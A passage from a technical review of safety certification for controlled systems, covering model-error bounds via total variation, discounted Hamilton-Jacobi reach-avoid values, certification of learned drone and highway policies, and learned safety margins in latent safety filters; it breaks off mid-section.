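Total variation also covers mistakes in the model itself. Suppose that, from every safe state, the real next-state distribution is within total variation distance $\tau$ of the model's. One can then couple the two systems so that, as long as they have agreed so far, they agree again at the next step with probability at least $1-\tau$. They agree for all $N$ steps with probability at least $(1-\tau)^N$, and two identical runs are either both safe or both unsafe. Therefore

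$$\big|P(\text{model stays safe})-P(\text{real system stays safe})\big|\ \le\ 1-(1-\tau)^N\ \le\ N\tau.$$

Suppose the model of the single heated room predicts a mean temperature that is off by 0.01 °C. Shifting a Gaussian by $d$ changes the probability of an event by at most

$$2\Phi\Big(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\ \approx\ \frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the probability that the noise falls in an interval of length $d$ centred on its peak. For $d=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.25$ it is about 0.016. Over 10 steps the linear bound $N\tau$ is about 0.16. Over 100 steps it is 1.6, which is vacuous, and the sharper bound $1-(1-\tau)^N$ is 0.80.

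No better bound is possible from $\tau$ and $N$ alone. If the model never fails and the real system fails with probability 0.016 at every step, whatever its state, the real system fails in 80% of 100-step runs. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a bound of this kind for discounted rewards. Their bound is tight including its constants and grows less than linearly with the transition error, whereas the standard result it improves, the simulation lemma, grows linearly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) states the simulation lemma in terms of total variation and cites Lobel and Parr as evidence that the lemma's dependence on horizon and error is tight. That is fair for small errors, but the linear bound overstates the worst case for large ones.

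The heated room is far from the worst case because its controller keeps correcting the temperature, so repeated errors of 0.01 °C shift it by at most 0.1 °C in total. If the room starts at 19.5 °C, it leaves its range in fewer than 0.2% of 100-step runs, with or without the error. The true difference in probability is therefore below 0.002, while the bound is 0.80. The bound is this loose because total variation counts a disagreement as permanent, even though its effect soon fades in a stable system.

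The model's noise distribution must also be accurate. If the real standard deviation is 0.26 °C and the model uses 0.25 °C, the total variation distance is about 0.019 per step, which is larger than the distance caused by the shifted mean.

### What happens as the noise vanishes

The comparison relies on noise to blur the difference between nearby states, so it gets worse as the noise shrinks. The table shows this for the single room. The second and third columns give the Lipschitz constant (per degree) of the safety probability, and the last gives the number of steps at which the linear bound for a 0.01 °C error first exceeds 1.

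| Noise (standard deviation, °C) | Constant from total variation | Constant $\lambda h_2$ | Effect of a 0.01 °C shift per step | Steps until vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 17 | 0.016 | 63 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 1,700 | 0.16 | 7 |
| 0.0025 | 144 | 174,000 | 0.95 | 2 |

Both constants grow without limit as the noise level $\sigma$ goes to zero. The one from total variation is proportional to $1/\sigma$. In Abate and colleagues' formula for $n$ rooms, the density's constant is proportional to $1/\sigma^{\,n+1}$, so it grows faster in higher dimensions. The case without noise is that of the stopping robot, whose safety probability is itself an indicator.

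A machine with less noise therefore gets a weaker guarantee than a noisier one with the same model error. Adding noise to the model alone doesn't help, because the added noise then counts as an error in total variation.

The noise also has to affect every state variable. Random gusts might push a drone sideways while its altitude follows exactly from its previous state and inputs. If the model's altitude is wrong by a nanometre, the real and modeled next states never coincide, and the total variation distance between their distributions is 1.

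### Bounds from the worst neighbouring cell

*Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (Schmid, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a drone of this kind, a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables. Noise acts directly on only two of them, the horizontal coordinates. Every 2.5 seconds, a planner chooses one of 100 commands and a tracking controller carries it out. The controller returns the other ten variables to zero at the end of each interval, so the planner's grid needs only two dimensions.

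The lower bound on the reach-avoid probability doesn't use a Lipschitz constant. Within each interval, the tracking controller applies the inputs it would use from the cell's centre, wherever in the cell the drone starts. Under the same noise, the real path then stays within a known distance $r$ of the path from the centre. The planner shrinks the safe set and the target by $r$. In the backward recursion, it also replaces the value of each cell the drone might enter with the lowest value among the neighbouring cells. The probability is a valid lower bound if the transition probabilities are exact.

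This method combines an eroded safe set with a recursion on probabilities. It can do better than a global constant because it uses the actual differences between neighbouring cells instead of the steepest slope anywhere. The computed lower bound was compared with the success rate in 100 simulated flights on each of five obstacle courses.

| Course | Computed lower bound | Simulated success rate |
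|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.995 | 0.91 |
| Letters | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Zigzag | 0.003 | 0.44 |
| Labyrinth | 0.003 | 0.40 |
| Balls | 0.000002 | 0.10 |

The last three bounds are almost zero because assuming the worst neighbour up to 40 times in a row makes a long, narrow passage look nearly impossible. Schmid and colleagues note that a finer grid would narrow the gap.

The first two bounds exceed the simulated success rates, which shouldn't happen with true lower bounds. The paper attributes this to sampling errors in the 100 test flights and in the 200 recorded flights per command that the planner uses to estimate transition probabilities. For the simple course, the test flights can't be the main cause, because if the true success rate were at least 99.5%, the chance of nine or more failures in 100 flights would be a few in a billion. The recorded flights are a more likely cause, because a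 planner that picks the best of 100 commands tends to pick ones whose recorded flights went unusually well. A real certificate would have to include a confidence margin for the estimated probabilities.

Grids also become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. *Upper bounds for the reach-avoid probability via robust optimization* (Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2015) avoids them. At each step of the recursion, it looks for a sum of Gaussian functions that lies above the reach-avoid probability at every relevant state. This works in problems with more than 20 state and input dimensions. However, the result is an upper bound on how well any controller could do, so it doesn't show that a particular controller is safe.

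### Bounded densities without a Lipschitz constant

The noise density does not have to be Lipschitz for the safety probability to be Lipschitz. For example, if the room's noise is uniform between −0.25 and 0.25 °C, its density jumps at both ends, so $h_2$ is infinite. But a shift of 0.01 °C changes the probability of any event by at most $0.01/0.5=0.02$, so the safety probability is still Lipschitz inside the range.

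Xue's proof that a continuous barrier exists when the density is bounded uses noise in much the same way. It starts from a barrier $v$ that may jump and replaces it with

$$w_j(x)=\inf_y\big\{v(y)+j\,\|x-y\|\big\}.$$

The function $w_j$ has Lipschitz constant $j$, never exceeds $v$, and approaches $v$ at every point as $j$ grows. For large $j$, $w_j$ and $v$ differ noticeably only on a set $E$ of small volume. If the density of the next state is at most $Q$, the system lands in $E$ with probability at most $Q$ times the volume of $E$. The expected value after one step is therefore almost the same for $w_j$ as for $v$.

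This change must fit within the barrier's spare margin, so the theorem requires a reach-avoid probability above the required level. For the room with Gaussian noise, $Q$ is about 1.6 per degree. As the noise shrinks, $Q$ grows, and $E$ must be smaller to have the same effect. The proof then generally needs a larger $j$, which makes the barrier steeper.

### Discrete models that preserve labels

The second way to keep the indicator uses the discrete model of Delgrange and colleagues instead of noise. In this model, any two different states are a distance 1 apart. The encoder $\phi$ turns each real state into a code of 9 to 16 bits, so the model has between 512 and 65,536 states. It copies labels such as "unsafe" or "target" directly into some of the bits, so safe and unsafe states never get the same code.

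With this distance, the reach-avoid probability on the model is 1-Lipschitz, like the indicators, because its values lie between 0 and 1. The comparison therefore needs no constant like $K$.

The quantity that transfers is a discounted reach-avoid probability,

$$V(s)=\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps until the system reaches the target without entering the unsafe set. If it never does, the term is 0. One can also read $V$ as the probability of reaching the target safely before a random stop that occurs with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step.

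Let $L$ be the average transition error. For each state the policy visits, it compares the code of the real next state with the model's prediction in total variation, and it averages the result over visits in the long run. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, averaged over the same states,

$$\mathbb E\,\big|V(s)-\bar V(\phi(s))\big|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar V$ is the value on the model. The same number bounds the average bisimulation distance between a real state and its code. This distance measures how differently two states can behave with respect to a whole family of discounted properties, so the guarantee isn't limited to one target.

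To prove the bound by coupling, we start the real system in its long-run distribution and run the model alongside it, pairing their codes as closely as possible. The probability that the codes first differ at step $t$ is at most $L$, because the real state has the same distribution at every step. A difference that first appears at step $t$ can change the value by at most $\gamma^t$, so summing $L\gamma^t$ over $t\ge1$ gives the bound.

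### The size of the transition error

At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is $99L$. Unless $L$ is below about 0.01, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 in the value requires $L$ to be at most about 0.0005.

In Delgrange and colleagues' experiments on five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the measured error $L$ was between 0.2 and 0.6 in most cases. At $\gamma=0.99$, these errors give bounds of about 20 to 59. Even with $L=0.2$, the bound stays below 1 only if $\gamma$ is below 0.83, which corresponds to a random stop after about six steps. The paper describes the measured errors as upper bounds on the difference in value, but its theorem multiplies them by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than 1 whenever $\gamma$ exceeds one half.

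The coupling proof allows a small improvement. The codes can separate for the first time only once, so the probabilities of first separating at each step add up to at most 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, this lowers the bound from 0.99 to 0.63 for $L=0.01$, but the bound is still 0.97 for $L=0.2$.

Part of the trouble may be how the paper estimates $L$. The estimate is the average of one minus the probability that the model gave to the code that actually followed. If a fair coin toss decides the next code and the model correctly gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, $L$ is 0 but the estimate is 0.5. Delgrange and colleagues therefore suggest that the true error is often lower than the estimate. In a deterministic environment, however, the true error and the estimate are equal, and the pole-balancing task is deterministic apart from its random starting positions.

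Coarse codes can cause a large error even in a simple system. Suppose a robot moves around a loop at exactly 1 cm per step, and each code covers a 10 cm cell of the track. The robot stays in the same cell on nine steps out of ten and moves to the next cell on the tenth. The model's only input is the cell, so its best prediction is "stay" with probability 0.9 and "move on" with 0.1. Its error is 0.1 on nine steps and 0.9 on the tenth, for an average of $L=0.18$.

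At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound on the difference in value is about 18. If the target is one of the cells, the actual difference is less than 0.04 on average, because the model gets the average speed right and its timing errors largely cancel. The bound doesn't reflect this because it is calculated from the worst case after the first disagreement.

A sampled estimate needs to be very accurate too. By the paper's formula, about 33,000 steps are enough to estimate $L$ to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. At $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 in $L$ adds 0.99 to the bound. Reducing this contribution to 0.05 would take about 13 million steps. The formula treats successive steps as independent, which they usually aren't, so the number needed could be higher.

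### Discounting, averaging and near misses

Even when $L$ is small enough, the guarantee differs from the original safety property in several ways. Discounting does not invalidate the guarantee when the goal is to reach a target. Because $\gamma^T$ is never more than 1, the discounted value is at most the true reach-avoid probability, so a high discounted value still guarantees a high probability.

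For failures, discounting errs in the dangerous direction. At $\gamma=0.99$, a certain collision at step 100 counts as 0.37, and one at step 500 counts as less than 0.01. If $V$ is the discounted probability of failure, then

$$P(\text{failure within }N\text{ steps})\ \le\ \frac{V}{\gamma^N}.$$

A discounted value of 0.05 therefore allows a failure probability of up to 14% within 100 steps, and the bound is vacuous for 500.

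A bound on the average over visited states is also weaker than a guarantee for a particular starting state. Delgrange and colleagues get that guarantee by dividing the bound by the fraction of time the system spends in the starting state. If every episode lasts 200 steps, starts from the same state and visits it only once, the bound becomes 200 times larger. In a continuous space, this fraction is zero for a typical state, so the bound is infinite.

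Coupling a single episode from its start gives a much tighter bound. The expected errors over its 200 steps add up to $200L$, so the probability of any event during the episode differs between the models by at most $200L$, with no discounting. For $L=0.001$ this bound is 0.2, while the discounted bound divided by the visiting fraction is about 20.

Any such average depends on which states the policy visits. A model with $L=0.001$ could be completely wrong in the 0.1% of visited states closest to an obstacle. If a new policy spends 5% of its time in those states, the old value of $L$ gives little information about its safety, and the error has to be measured again.

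Finally, the distance between codes ignores how close two states are, so the transition error has the same weakness that total variation had for the stopping robot. If a boundary between cells separates the predicted and real rest points, the error is 1, whether the points differ by a harmless rounding error or by enough to mean a collision.

The method also assumes that the labels of real states are exact. If the "unsafe" label comes from a sensor with an error of 1 cm, the encoder can mark a robot that is touching the wall as safe. The discrete model then handles the jump between safe and unsafe correctly but for the wrong state.

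## Reach-avoid values built from signed distances

Comparing safety probabilities directly requires noisy transitions or a discrete model with exact labels. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of optimal control, avoids both requirements by replacing the reach-avoid probability with a margin built from the signed distances to the target and the unsafe set. The value of a state is the largest margin that a controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance.

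### The best margin against the worst disturbance

Let the next state be $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,d_t)$, where the controller picks $u_t$ and the disturbance $d_t$ can take any value within known limits. The disturbance can stand for wind, another vehicle's behaviour or the error of a learned model. The target margin $r(x)$ is positive exactly on the target, and the safety margin $c(x)$ is positive exactly on the safe states. Signed distances qualify, as do other Lipschitz functions with the same signs. The reach-avoid value is

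$$V(x)=\max_\pi\,\min_\phi\,\sup_{t\ge0}\ \min\Big\{r(x_t),\ \min_{\tau\le t}c(x_\tau)\Big\},$$

where $\pi$ is the control policy and $\phi$ the disturbance policy, which can react to the state and to the chosen control. For a single trajectory, the expression after the two policies is the robustness of "stay safe until reaching the target", in the version that also requires safety on arrival. $V(x)$ is positive exactly when some policy reaches the target safely against every disturbance.

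Over a horizon of $N$ steps, this value is Lipschitz. If two trajectories receive the same controls and disturbances, the distance between them grows by at most a factor of $L_f$ per step, where $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$ in $x$. The value's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most $L\max(1,L_f^N)$, where $L$ is the larger of the Lipschitz constants of $r$ and $c$. If $L_f$ exceeds 1, this bound grows with $N$, and over an unlimited horizon the value can be discontinuous.

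### A jump at x = 0.5

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, give a one-dimensional example:

$$x_{t+1}=1.01\,x_t+0.01\,(u_t+d_t),\qquad |u_t|\le1,\quad |d_t|\le0.5.$$

The target is $x<-1$ and the safe states are $x>-2$, with margins $r(x)=-(x+1)$ and $c(x)=x+2$, both capped at $\pm10$. The best control is $u=-1$ and the worst disturbance is $d=0.5$. Together they give $x_{t+1}=1.01x_t-0.005$, or

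$$x_t-0.5=1.01^t\,(x_0-0.5).$$

A state that starts below 0.5 moves left, slowly at first, and eventually enters the target. As it moves further in, $r$ rises and $c$ falls until both equal 0.5 at $x=-1.5$. The value is therefore about 0.5 for every start between $-1.5$ and 0.5, however close to 0.5. A state that starts at exactly 0.5 stays there, so its value is $r(0.5)=-1.5$.

The undiscounted margin does not depend on how long the state takes to reach the target. Starting from $0.5-s$, the state needs about $\log(1.5/s)/\log1.01$ steps, so each tenfold reduction in $s$ adds about 231 steps.

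This jump causes the same trouble for transfer as the jump in the safety indicator. Suppose the real system drifts right by an extra 0.0001 per step. The point where it can get stuck then moves from 0.5 to 0.49. At the starting point 0.49, the value is about 0.5 on the model and $-1.49$ on the real system.

### How discounting removes the jump

Li and colleagues multiply each margin by a power of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

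$$V_\gamma(x)=\max_\pi\,\min_\phi\,\sup_{t\ge0}\ \min\Big\{\gamma^t r(x_t),\ \min_{\tau\le t}\gamma^\tau c(x_\tau)\Big\}.$$

Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a sign, so $V_\gamma$ is positive on exactly the same states as $V$. It satisfies the Bellman equation $V_\gamma=B[V_\gamma]$, with

$$B[Z](x)=\max_u\min_d\min\big\{c(x),\ \max\{r(x),\ \gamma Z(f(x,u,d))\}\big\}.$$

The operator $B$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two bounded functions closer together. If $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ differ by at most $D$ everywhere, then $\gamma Z_1$ and $\gamma Z_2$ differ by at most $\gamma D$ at the next state. The maxima and minima can't enlarge this difference, for the same reason that robustness is Lipschitz, so $B[Z_1]$ and $B[Z_2]$ also differ by at most $\gamma D$. The equation therefore has only one bounded solution, and applying $B$ repeatedly converges to it from any starting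 guess.

Without discounting, the equation has false solutions. In the example, one of them assigns the value 0.4 to every $x\ge0.5$ and keeps the true values elsewhere. From any such $x$, the disturbance can keep the next state at or above 0.5, so the right side of the equation is again 0.4. An algorithm that converged to this solution would classify these losing states as winning. Earlier methods avoided the problem by solving a series of approximate equations with $\gamma$ approaching 1, whereas Li and colleagues need only one equation.

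Li and colleagues also prove that $V_\gamma$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $\gamma L_f<1$. Their proof compares two trajectories. After $t$ steps, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at most $L_f^t$, and the discount multiplies the effect of that distance by $\gamma^t$. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, give a shorter proof for systems without disturbances, which also works for systems with disturbances. If $Z$ has constant $L$, then $\gamma Z(f(x,u,d))$ has constant at most $\gamma L_fL$, which is below $L$. Taking maxima and minima with $r$ and $c$ keeps the constant at $L$, so $B[Z]$ also has constant $L$. Applying $B$ repeatedly, starting from $\min\{r,c\}$, therefore gives functions with constant $L$, and their limit $V_\gamma$ has the same constant.

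In the example $L_f=1.01$, so the theorem requires $\gamma<1/1.01\approx0.990$. For $\gamma$ between this bound and 1, the jump still disappears, but the slope can be infinite. At a distance $s$ to the left of 0.5, $V_\gamma$ is roughly proportional to $s^p$ with $p=\log(1/\gamma)/\log1.01$. For $\gamma=0.999$, $p$ is about 0.1, so the slope at 0.5 is infinite. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) reaches similar conclusions for a related value in continuous time. That value is continuous over an infinite horizon, but a global Lipschitz bound requires the discount rate to exceed the growth rate of the dynamics.

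Discounting can't remove the discontinuity from a problem defined with an indicator. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) smooths the indicator in such a problem, which makes the value Lipschitz. As the smoothing narrows, the Lipschitz values converge to the discontinuous one, but their Lipschitz constants grow without bound.

### The margin fades with time

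The discounted value shrinks as the journey to the target gets longer. The table gives approximate values for the example under the best control and the worst disturbance.

| Start | Steps to enter the target | No discount | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.0004 |
| 0.4 | 273 | 0.5 | 0.024 | $10^{-7}$ |
| 0.49 | 504 | 0.5 | 0.0023 | $7\times10^{-13}$ |
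| 0.5 | never | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from 0.49, the state enters the target at step 504 and reaches its best margin at about step 532. By then, a discount factor of 0.99 has reduced a margin of 0.49 to 0.0023.

Every start at or above 0.5 has a discounted value of exactly 0, because the disturbance can keep the state out of the target while the discount shrinks its negative margin towards zero. Any positive error in the learned value there would classify a losing state as winning. If the error is at most 0.01, an engineer can prevent this by accepting only learned values above 0.01. This rule could reject winning states to the right of 0.46 at $\gamma=0.99$, and to the right of about $-0.43$ at $\gamma=0.95$. The latter region is more than a third of the winning range from $-2$ to 0.5.

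A discounted value still gives bounds on the time to reach the target and on the safety margin along the way. If the value is $v>0$, some policy reaches the target within $\log(v/r_{\max})/\log\gamma$ steps, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible target margin, and keeps the safety margin at or above $v/\gamma^\tau$ at each step $\tau$ until then. In the example, the target margin $r$ is below 1 on safe states, so a value of 0.0023 at $\gamma=0.99$ means the policy reaches the target within about 600 steps. Tabbara and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind for their computed lower bounds.

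### Transfer from a learned model

The discounted value has a simple transfer bound. Suppose the real next state is always within $\beta$ of the learned model's, for the same state, control and disturbance. If the model's value has Lipschitz constant $L$, replacing the model's next state with the real one changes the right side of the Bellman equation by at most $\gamma L\beta$. The contraction property limits the total effect of these changes over all later steps, so

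$$|V_\gamma^{\text{real}}(x)-V_\gamma^{\text{model}}(x)|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma L\beta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The real system can therefore win from $x$ if the model's value at $x$ is larger than the right side. At $x=0$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the value is 0.12, so the bound allows an error of about 0.0012 per step. The true limit is 0.005, because with an error that large the state can get stuck at $x=0$. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.95 reduces the bound's multiplier from 99 to 19 but reduces the value by a much larger factor, so the bound allows an error of only about 0.00002.

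An engineer who knows $\beta$ in advance can do better by adding the model error to the disturbance before computing the value. The guarantee then needs no Lipschitz condition, as with barriers that allow for an adversary's choice of the next state. In the example, this recovers the full tolerance of 0.005. However, the method requires computing the value exactly or certifying its sign.

### Two ways to certify a learned policy

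Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train three neural networks, which represent the controller, the disturbance and the value. Training may stop at a poor solution even when the Bellman error is small, so they don't trust the sign of the learned value. Instead, they check the learned policy from a chosen starting state $\bar x_0$ and from every state within $\varepsilon_x$ of it.

The first check uses Lipschitz constants. It simulates the policy for $T$ steps without disturbance, recording the states $\bar x_t$ and the controls. If the same controls act on a nearby starting state with disturbances of size at most $\varepsilon_d$, the resulting trajectory stays within

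$$\Delta_t=L_x^t\,\varepsilon_x+L_d\,\varepsilon_d\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}L_x^\tau$$

of the simulated one. Here $L_x$ and $L_d$ are the constants of the dynamics in the state and the disturbance. The starting states pass if, at some step $t\le T$, the target margin exceeds $L_r\Delta_t$ and the safety margin has exceeded $L_c\Delta_\tau$ at every step $\tau\le t$, where $L_r$ and $L_c$ are the margins' own constants. This is an eroded safe set with a separate margin for each step. The discount has no effect on the result, since only the signs matter.

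The second check uses second-order cone programming, a type of convex optimization that can handle limits on the length of a vector. It uses linear bounds on the dynamics and limits on the disturbance and starting state to describe the states reachable at each step, then finds the smallest value of each target and safety margin over those states. If these minima are all positive at the required steps, every starting state in the neighbourhood reaches the target safely. This check is slower but often less conservative, because it minimizes the actual margins instead of subtracting a worst-case change from them. The computation time for both checks grows polynomially with the number of state variables and the horizon.

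Both checks replay a fixed sequence of controls, so they don't account for the controller's ability to correct disturbances as they occur. In the one-dimensional example, disturbances spread the possible states over an interval of width $1.01^t-1$, even from an exactly known start. All of these states must fit between $-2$ and $-1$ on arrival, so the trajectory can last at most 69 steps. Neither check can therefore certify any start between $-0.25$ and $0.5$, although a controller with feedback can reach the target safely from every start in that range.

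### The drone and highway experiments

The first test was a race between two small drones, with 12 state variables in total. The learned policy had to overtake the other drone on the way to a gate of radius 0.3 m, stay out of the air pushed down by the other drone's propellers, and allow for unknown accelerations of up to 0.1 m/s². The second test was a simulated highway with 10 state variables, where one car had to overtake another while avoiding oncoming traffic.

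Li and colleagues compared their policy with DDPG-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian and CPO, three constrained reinforcement learning methods. They drew starting states from the learned winning set, where the learned value is positive, and from the set certified by cone programming. CPO did not converge on the drone task.

| Task and starting states | DDPG-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian | CPO | Reach-avoid policy |
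|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, learned set | 62.8% | 80.1% | – | 88.9% |
| Drone, certified set | 96.7% | 99.5% | – | 100% |
| Highway, learned set | 94.3% | 91.5% | 95.7% | 99.2% |
| Highway, certified set | 91.1% | 88.5% | 94.5% | 100% |

The 11% failure rate in the drone's learned set shows why certification matters. The comparison within the certified sets favours the reach-avoid policy, because the researchers built those sets from that policy's trajectories. They also drew the disturbances at random, which is a weak test of a worst-case guarantee. The evidence for that guarantee is therefore mainly the proof.

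On real drones, the policy overtook from all 50 certified starting states tested, excluding a few crashes that the researchers attributed to low batteries or failures of the motion-tracking cameras. The certificate doesn't cover such faults because they fall outside the assumed disturbance limits.

Both tasks used $\gamma=0.95$, with certification horizons of 15 steps for the drones and 30 for the highway. The discount leaves 46% of a margin after 15 steps and 21% after 30, so margins faded much less than in the one-dimensional example. Lower discount factors made the learned sets smaller, and higher ones made training less stable. Both checks could run about ten times a second for starting states within 0.1 of the current one, which is fast enough to use during operation.

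### Heavy discounting in continuous time

Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, extend the discounted value to continuous time. They multiply margins by $e^{-\gamma t}$, so $\gamma$ is now a rate and a larger $\gamma$ means heavier discounting. Distances between trajectories grow by at most a factor of $e^{L_ft}$, so the value is Lipschitz if $\gamma>L_f$.

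The winning set is the same for every $\gamma$ in theory, but not in numerical computations. One test system moves along a line at a speed of at most 1 and must get within 1 of the origin without being 2 or more away at any time. A state near the outer limit needs one second to arrive, or 50 computation steps of 0.02 seconds. At $\gamma=100$, the true value there has a magnitude of about $10^{-46}$. The solver met its convergence criterion after 6 steps, so it had not computed the 50 intermediate values that the controller needs. Larger values from neighbouring losing states also distorted the edge of the winning set.

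The same trade-off appeared in a simulated Dubins car with $L_f=1$. Raising $\gamma$ from 1.5 to 10,000 cut the average computation time from 76 to 1.9 seconds. The controllers reached the target at $\gamma=1.5$ and 3 but stopped early at 5 and 10. Li, Gong and Herbert suggest choosing $\gamma$ between $L_f$ and $3L_f$.

A positive margin on reaching the target doesn't guarantee that the system will stay there. In their test, the car repeatedly left the target and returned. For the stabilize-avoid problem, they replace the target with a smaller region inside it from which a second controller can keep the system close to a chosen point. The reach-avoid controller drives the car to this region, and the second controller takes over. The car then also stays safe after arrival, provided the region contains no unsafe states.

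### Bounds on a grid

For systems without disturbances, Tabbara and colleagues avoid relying on the uncertain sign of a learned value by computing upper and lower bounds on a grid. For each cell and control, they find every cell that the system could enter next. The lower bound uses the worst of these cells and the smallest margins within the current cell, and the upper bound uses the best and the largest. Every state in the cell wins if the lower bound is positive, and loses if the upper bound is zero or negative and the controller has finitely many controls.

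These conclusions are valid on any grid and don't require a Lipschitz value. The Lipschitz condition matters for the accuracy of the bounds. If $\gamma L_f<1$ and the system never leaves the grid, both bounds are within

$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

of the true value once the iteration has converged, where $\varepsilon$ is half the width of a cell. For the paper's Dubins car, $L_f\approx1.35$, so the theorem requires $\gamma<0.741$. The main experiments used 0.96 and are therefore outside the theorem, although their classifications remain valid. In 40 runs on a version of the car that satisfies the theorem, the largest gap between the upper and lower bounds was 63% to 73% of the guaranteed error. With $\gamma=0.7$ and the finest grid, the guaranteed error was about 0.25, half of the largest possible target margin.

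With 1.7 million cells and $\gamma=0.96$, the computation took under three seconds and certified 57% of the cells as winning. The researchers ran one simulation from each of these cells, and every run reached the target within the predicted time and with the predicted safety margins. By splitting undecided cells, the method classified 88% to 98% of the state space in systems with two to four dimensions. In five dimensions, it ran out of memory after classifying 11.5%. The local checks of Li and colleagues scale better, but they cover only the neighbourhoods chosen for testing.

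Tabbara and colleagues also point out that discounting fails when the task is only to stay safe forever. The discounted safety margin of a trajectory that never fails tends to zero, so its infimum over time is zero. Every permanently safe state therefore has value 0, and no lower bound on that value can be positive. They set $\gamma=1$ for these problems, which restores a useful margin but loses the contraction and the Lipschitz guarantee.

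### A worst-case answer without a probability

A positive reach-avoid value guarantees success against every disturbance within the assumed limits, but it doesn't give a probability of success. That requires separate evidence about the disturbances. If they stay within those limits for a whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$, a controller that achieves the positive value succeeds with at least that probability.

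A value of zero or below doesn't imply that failure is likely. In the one-dimensional example, the worst-case value classifies starts at 0.5 and 0.95 as losing, but the state stays at 0.5 only if the disturbance is at its upper limit on every step. If disturbances are instead independent and uniform between $-0.5$ and 0.5, the controller succeeds almost every time from 0.5 and in about 99% of runs from 0.95.

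*From Global to Local* (2026) combines the discounted reach-avoid value with a probabilistic check based on scenario optimization, which uses random samples to bound, with a stated confidence, how often a new sample would violate a condition. The condition tested here comes from the reach-avoid value.

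## Safety margins learned from failure labels

Reach-avoid values require a safety margin that can be computed at every state. Signed distance provides one for collisions, but nobody has a formula for how close an open bag is to spilling or a cloth is to tearing. In such tasks the robot sees only camera images, and people can label a frame as safe or failed much more easily than they can judge how close the robot came to failing. A neural network therefore has to learn the margin from these binary labels.

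### Latent safety filters

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the latent safety filter for such tasks. The filter relies on a latent world model, which has two learned parts. An encoder compresses each observation into a latent state vector $z$, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action.

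A further network, the margin function $\ell(z)$, classifies latent states. It should be positive for safe frames and negative for failed ones, and it learns by minimizing

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sign}}=\mathbb E_{\text{safe}}\big[\max(0,\ \delta-\ell(z))\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{failed}}\big[\max(0,\ \delta+\ell(z))\big].$$

This loss is zero when every safe frame scores at least $\delta$ and every failed frame scores at most $-\delta$. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates a discounted safety value, which is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can. If the robot's usual policy proposes an action whose value is too low, a safety policy takes over. *When World Models Lie* (2026) still describes the margin in these filters as a classifier learned from failure labels.

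### Why a good classifier recreates the jump

Suppose the latent states of two consecutive frames, one just before a spill becomes visible and one just after, are a distance $\eta$ apart. For zero loss, $\ell$ must fall from $\delta$ to $-\delta$ between them, so its slope there must be at least $2\delta/\eta$. With $\delta=0.75$ and $\eta=0.05$, this bound is 30.

The loss does not require $\ell$ to vary away from the boundary. A frame just before the spill and a frame of a bag lying untouched on a table can both score $\delta$ with zero loss. Designers also bound $\ell$, typically between −1 and 1, so that the safety value is well defined. A well-trained classifier therefore tends to saturate, with a flat region on each side and a steep drop between them, much like the safety indicator. A neural network with standard activations has a finite Lipschitz constant, but here the constant can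 be too large to be useful.

Saturation also makes it hard to correct an action gently, as Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, explain. Their filter looks for the action $a$ closest to the policy's own that satisfies

$$Q(z,a)-\epsilon\ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(Q(z,a_{\text{safe}})-\epsilon\big),$$

where $Q$ is the safety value after taking an action, $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety policy's action, $\epsilon$ is a small buffer and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. This is a control barrier function, which limits how fast the value may fall, whereas the earlier barrier functions bound a probability. If $Q$ is almost flat, nearly every action passes until the robot is about to fail.

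Nakamura and colleagues also prove that the discounted safety value has Lipschitz constant at most

$$L_\ell\,\max\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\}\qquad\text{if }\gamma L_f<1,$$

where $L_\ell$ and $L_f$ are the constants of the margin and the dynamics. They conclude that a smooth value requires a smooth margin, but an upper bound shows only that a smooth margin is sufficient. The condition on $\gamma$ also fails for their own simulated car. With metres and radians weighted equally, $L_f$ is about 1.05, and the listed discount factor of 0.995 gives $\gamma L_f\approx1.045$. They acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in a learned latent space, so the theorem is best read as a motivation for their method.

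### A loss with a target slope

To get a gentler margin from the same labels, Nakamura and colleagues minimize

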